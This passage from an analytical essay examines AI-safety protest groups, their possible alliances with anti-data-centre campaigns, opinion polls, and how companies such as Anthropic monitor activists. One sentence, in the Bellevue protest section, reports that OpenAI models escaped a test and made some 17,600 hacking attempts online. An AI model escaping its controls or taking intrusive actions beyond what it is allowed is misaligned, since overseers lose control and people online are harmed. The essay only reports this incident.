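The encouraging examples apply less well to AI mainly because restricting it requires international agreement. The campaigners at Wyhl achieved their aim when the plant there was cancelled. When Europe restricted GM crops, farmers grew them in America instead, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. European campaigners could accept that outcome, but if superintelligence is as dangerous as AI campaigners believe, moving its development to another country achieves nothing. A few stubborn governments did change GM policy for a whole continent, which is still a useful precedent for ControlAI's plan to start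 with national bans. But those governments had vetoes inside the EU, whereas no country has a veto over what the United States and China build.

A commenter on the related essay *Efficacy of AI Activism* thinks campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from GM crops and nuclear power, because those industries could not spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and governments did not see them as uniquely important to national competitiveness. Events since 2023 support this. *Go Mobilize?* cited as encouraging that biotech firms had spent more on lobbying than AI companies had, including over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. Washington lobbyists earned almost as much from AI in 2025 alone.

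The lessons about running a group hold up better, because they don't depend on the technology. Clamshell and Extinction Rebellion both got into trouble because nobody had the authority to make a quick decision that members would accept, or to stop a small group from acting in everyone's name. PauseAI has dealt with this by controlling its chapters. Clamshell argued over whether damaging property counts as violence, and Stop AI has at least settled that question in advance by deciding that it does. Splitting up doesn't reliably end the dispute. Clamshell's radicals had the same quarrel in their new group, and Stop AI had its own crisis over nonviolence when it expelled Sam Kirchner.

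AI campaigners have hardly begun to think about what to do if they win, a problem suggested by Just Stop Oil's return to street protest. An oilfield takes years to develop, so protesters have time to regroup if a government reverses its policy, but a lab that had paused could resume training within days, when the campaigners who won the pause might already have disbanded.

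## Allies, public opinion and the response of companies and authorities

On 5 December 2026 Extinction Rebellion helped to lead the March Against the Machines, a protest about AI in London. Hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Many came because of concerns about data centres, housing or jobs. Campaigners who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about whether to treat these people as allies.

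### Who is protesting, and about what

Mills names two organisers for the December march, Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug, the group that had shared PauseAI UK's march in February. Socialist Worker's *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (2026) credits only Pull the Plug, so Extinction Rebellion may have had a smaller role. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* invited "any and all organisations and individuals concerned about the impacts of AI". Its list of impacts includes misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction. The group's form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, offered climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, so anyone who came because of superintelligence had to tick "Other".

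A coach brought 35 people from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. One, a farmer and local councillor, worried about water after a bad drought, although XLinks says its cooling system won't drain local supplies. A speaker from east London said a data centre planned for Brick Lane would speed up gentrification. A student talked about graduating into an economy with few jobs. A placard that read "Stop AI before it stops us" came closest to PauseAI's message.

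In the United States, the students arrested in Washington on 10 August were also mostly concerned with issues other than AI risk. Common Dreams reported that they came from a training session on how to organise campuses against "tech companies propping up authoritarianism", run by the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), QuitGPT and the Young Democratic Socialists of America. More than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's lobbying office with signs such as "OpenAI Bought My Senator", and police arrested 13 of them after two hours.

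Later that week, protesters in Bellevue, near Seattle, raised both kinds of concern. They dressed as rogue AI agents in hot pink vests and sang about the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test in July and made some 17,600 hacking attempts and other intrusive actions online. They also objected to data centres and energy use. According to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, this was one of a series of "Dump Big Tech" protests, most of them about data centres, in more than 20 states.

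| Protest or campaign | Main concerns | Extinction or loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI rally, 21 November 2026 | Advanced AI without safety checks or democratic control | Yes, the main reason |
| March Against the Machines, 5 December 2026 | Data centres, jobs, surveillance, corporate power | On some placards |
| Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office, 10 August 2026 | Political influence, jobs, water | Not a stated aim |
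| Bellevue protest, August 2026 | Data centres, energy, an uncontrolled AI race | Yes, alongside the others |
| Local campaigns against data centres | Bills, water, noise, property values | Rarely |

The local campaigns are by far the largest part of this opposition, and no group that campaigns about extinction can show comparable results. *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 142 groups in 24 US states. Over two years, local opposition blocked projects worth at least $18 billion and delayed another $46 billion. A separate Heatmap Pro review found that 25 projects were cancelled in 2025 after local objections, four times as many as in 2024.

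These campaigns do not always draw big crowds. About 200 people marched on Virginia's state capital against data centres in early 2026, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. PauseAI's November rally reportedly drew around 1,000, apparently more than the much broader march two weeks later. Zoning boards listen to residents, so opponents of a data centre may achieve more at a planning meeting than at a march.

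### The case for joining forces

The obvious reason to form an alliance is to gain more supporters. PauseAI believes politicians act when they see that voters care, and far more voters care about electricity bills than about superintelligence. Similarly, in Social Change Lab's message trial, environmental harms and job losses moved people to act much more than extinction did. Campaigners who expect disaster within a few years also have little time to wait for others to oppose the labs for the same reason they do.

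The groups also agree that the public should have a say in decisions about AI. Pull the Plug wants democratic oversight of AI, and after the December march it held an assembly to discuss the results of a citizens' assembly on the subject. PauseAI wants any return to frontier training to be under democratic control. They could campaign together for a law that gave the public a say, even if they disagreed about what the public should decide.

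Some local victories might also slow the labs, which need data centres to train models, though a company that can't build in one county can try another. Nobody has shown that the cancelled projects delayed a frontier model.

Stop AI has talked more about surveillance and jobs since its crisis in 2025. People who work in AI companies' buildings might also join the movement. In late summer 2026, the security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic authorised a strike over pay, and their union's president questioned how anyone could live in San Francisco on $22 an hour.

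### The case for a movement about extinction alone

People who prefer a narrow movement worry that their partners would stop campaigning too early. Partners with different goals can march together, but a government can satisfy one and ignore the other. If XLinks moved its project out of Devon, the residents of Great Torrington would have won, but AI would be no safer. A treaty banning superintelligence would do nothing for Brick Lane if the data centre there ran ordinary business software.

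A broad alliance might also drive away supporters whom the extinction message attracts. A Pull the Plug organiser told Socialist Worker that AI was "extractive capitalism at its worst", while Luciana Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign in the House of Lords, wants Britain to invest more in AI. Lab employees who fear superintelligence might stay away from a rally against their whole industry. AI was not yet strongly polarising when Battiston and colleagues ran their survey, and a movement that looked like part of the left could change that. But opposition to data centres crosses party lines in the United States, so the risk is greater with some allies than with others.

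The extinction message has also attracted support on its own. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK told Foot that after Jacob Coxon's warning in September "suddenly the message clicks". Sign-ups then surged, which is encouraging for the narrow approach, but news of rogue AI agents may have contributed, and signing up takes less effort than fighting a planning application.

A group that works with partners also risks being blamed for what they do. In the German experiment by Joly and colleagues, some readers blamed peaceful climate demonstrators for a blockade they had not staged. PauseAI can expel a volunteer who breaks its code, but it cannot expel an ally. If Extinction Rebellion did something like its action on London's trains during a joint campaign, PauseAI would probably suffer for it, however strict its own rules.

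Opponents of data centres also risk being associated with attacks by others. After the attack on Altman's home, the writer Jasmine Sun described both local opposition to data centres and assassination attempts as forms of "AI populism". The political scientist Dave Karpf called this ridiculous. He argued that an attack discredits any movement people associate with it, so Altman had an interest in linking this one to all his critics, and writers should not help him. Karpf said that people who write to legislators and go to zoning meetings have "practically nothing in common" with followers of Eliezer Yudkowsky.

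Karpf is right about zoning meetings, but he too lumps different people together. He refers to "Yudkowsky fans throwing molotov cocktails", in the plural, when police had accused one man, and he ignores the many people who share Yudkowsky's fears and write to legislators. The sociologist Alex Hanna made a milder version of Karpf's argument to Roytburg, saying that most people angry about AI are ordinary consumers who were promised something better. Anyone proposing a coalition therefore has to persuade both sides. A campaigner against a data centre may see little benefit in sharing a platform with someone who says the world is about to end.

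Groups that worked together on particular bills but marched separately would avoid some of these problems. They would lose some of the numbers that make a coalition attractive, but each group would be responsible mainly for its own conduct.

### What polls can and cannot show

Polls show widespread unease about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. A Gallup poll published in spring 2026 found that more than half of Generation Z in the US used AI regularly, but fewer than a fifth felt hopeful about it. About a third said it made them angry, and nearly half said it made them afraid. Gallup's researcher attributed this partly to the job market. In Britain, 35% of graduates think AI threatens their career prospects, according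 to a survey cited by Huck.

Support for stopping superintelligence also looks strong. In a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or ever. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI found support in Britain too. Both polls come from organisations that campaign to stop superintelligence, and it is easy to agree that something should be safe before anyone builds it. People might answer differently if told that a ban could mean slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI.

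None of these polls measured whether people had heard of PauseAI or Stop AI, or what they thought of violence against AI companies. Roytburg saw a generational divide in reactions to the attack on Altman's home, with older commentators mostly sympathetic to Altman and many comments on Instagram and TikTok cheering the attacker. But people who post such comments are not a random sample of their generation, and some were presumably joking.

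These polls also can't show whether the attack changed public opinion. Gallup had already released its results when Roytburg wrote about them four days after the attack, so the interviews almost certainly took place before it. The results could serve as a baseline if Gallup repeated the questions. Even then, a change by the end of the year might have more to do with rogue AI agents, Coxon's resignation or job losses than with the firebomb in April.

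### What companies and authorities have done

The court cases so far have restricted where protesters can go but not what they can say. A judge ordered Guido Reichstadter to stay away from OpenAI, and police later jailed him for allegedly returning. The San Francisco District Attorney prosecuted Wynd Kaufmyn for obstructing OpenAI's doors. In London, the Metropolitan Police watched the December march and had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

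Federal prosecutors did not treat the attack on Altman's home as a case against the movement either. Early reports suggested that Daniel Moreno-Gama might face domestic terrorism charges, but neither charge in the criminal complaint was for terrorism.

Companies have mainly spent more on protection. An executive at a security firm described "a clear uptick" in demand from technology companies, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures*. Guards often find it hard to tell whether someone is a threat. On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence, according to The Currency's *The AI backlash has tech executives fearing for their lives*, which carries a Wall Street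 Journal report.

Anthropic's security work has attracted the most criticism. In September 2026 Daniel Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists and a "pre-crime" approach to predicting incidents. He had three main pieces of evidence:

- **A protest alert.** In a 2025 podcast, an Anthropic security manager said that Samdesk, a company that detects risks for clients, had warned Anthropic that organisers had moved a protest forward. With an hour's notice, the security team took a visiting executive into his hotel through a service entrance.
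- **Reports to police.** Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". It reported one man who had told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking. Anthropic refused to show police the messages, citing its own policy.
- **A job advertisement.** Anthropic wanted an analyst to "identify, assess, track, and investigate" threats including terrorism, crime and activism.

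A second Anthropic job advertisement, for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, also lists activism among the threats to track, alongside crime and insider risk. It mentions a separate Protective Intelligence team, which assesses "individuals and groups who may pose a risk to our people". A protest group could fall into that category, although the advertisement does not identify any that has.

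Anthropic did not respond to Boguslaw's request for comment. His evidence shows that the company watches for protests, treats activism as a possible threat and follows some individuals whose behaviour worries it, but not that it keeps files on people for marching. Tech Times' *Anthropic To Track Anti-AI Activists Before Crime Using 'Predictive' Surveillance* (2026) is much more cautious than its headline and found no evidence that the company had investigated anyone at the protest in the podcast or reported them to police. There is also no evidence that Anthropic used Claude to monitor the protest. Anthropic's rules forbid customers from using its products for predictive policing.

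Entering a hotel by the back door seems harmless, and few people would want a company to ignore a man who says he has a rifle and a target. Listing activism alongside terrorism without saying which kinds of activism count is harder to defend. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has urged the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure. Boguslaw fears that if it does, officials might treat ordinary opponents of the labs as extremists, though the designation would not by itself make lawful protest a crime.

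### Whether suspicion helps or hurts the case for nonviolence

Advocates of nonviolence have to persuade frightened and impatient members that restraint is worthwhile. They argue in part that lawful protesters get a hearing and keep their freedom. That argument is harder to make if a company puts a march and a bomb threat in the same category.

Karpf argues that AI companies will face a backlash whatever they do, and can only choose between a legitimate one and an illegitimate one. If they use their money to get around planning boards and elections, he says, some people will turn to firebombs. He cites the Luddites, who could not legally form unions. Having legitimate ways to object did not stop Moreno-Gama, but it does let groups like PauseAI offer other people an alternative to violence.

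Stop AI warned the labs when Sam Kirchner disappeared, and PauseAI kept Moreno-Gama's remaining messages for investigators. Activists may hesitate to give such help again if they think a company is collecting information on them, so the companies could also lose useful information.

Heavy-handed treatment sometimes wins protesters sympathy, as it did for the civil rights marchers whom Omar Wasow studied. But a company's monitoring produces no pictures of violence, so PauseAI is unlikely to gain many supporters from an Anthropic analyst reading its event page.

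Nonviolent groups share the blame for attacks by people they barely know, so careful monitoring could help them if it stopped an attacker before he acted. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. That is a reason to monitor people who make threats, but not peaceful protesters. Nobody has measured how either kind of monitoring affects activists. Anthropic could reduce the risk of alienating peaceful ones by defining what it means by "activism" and giving protest groups a named person to call when they are worried about someone.
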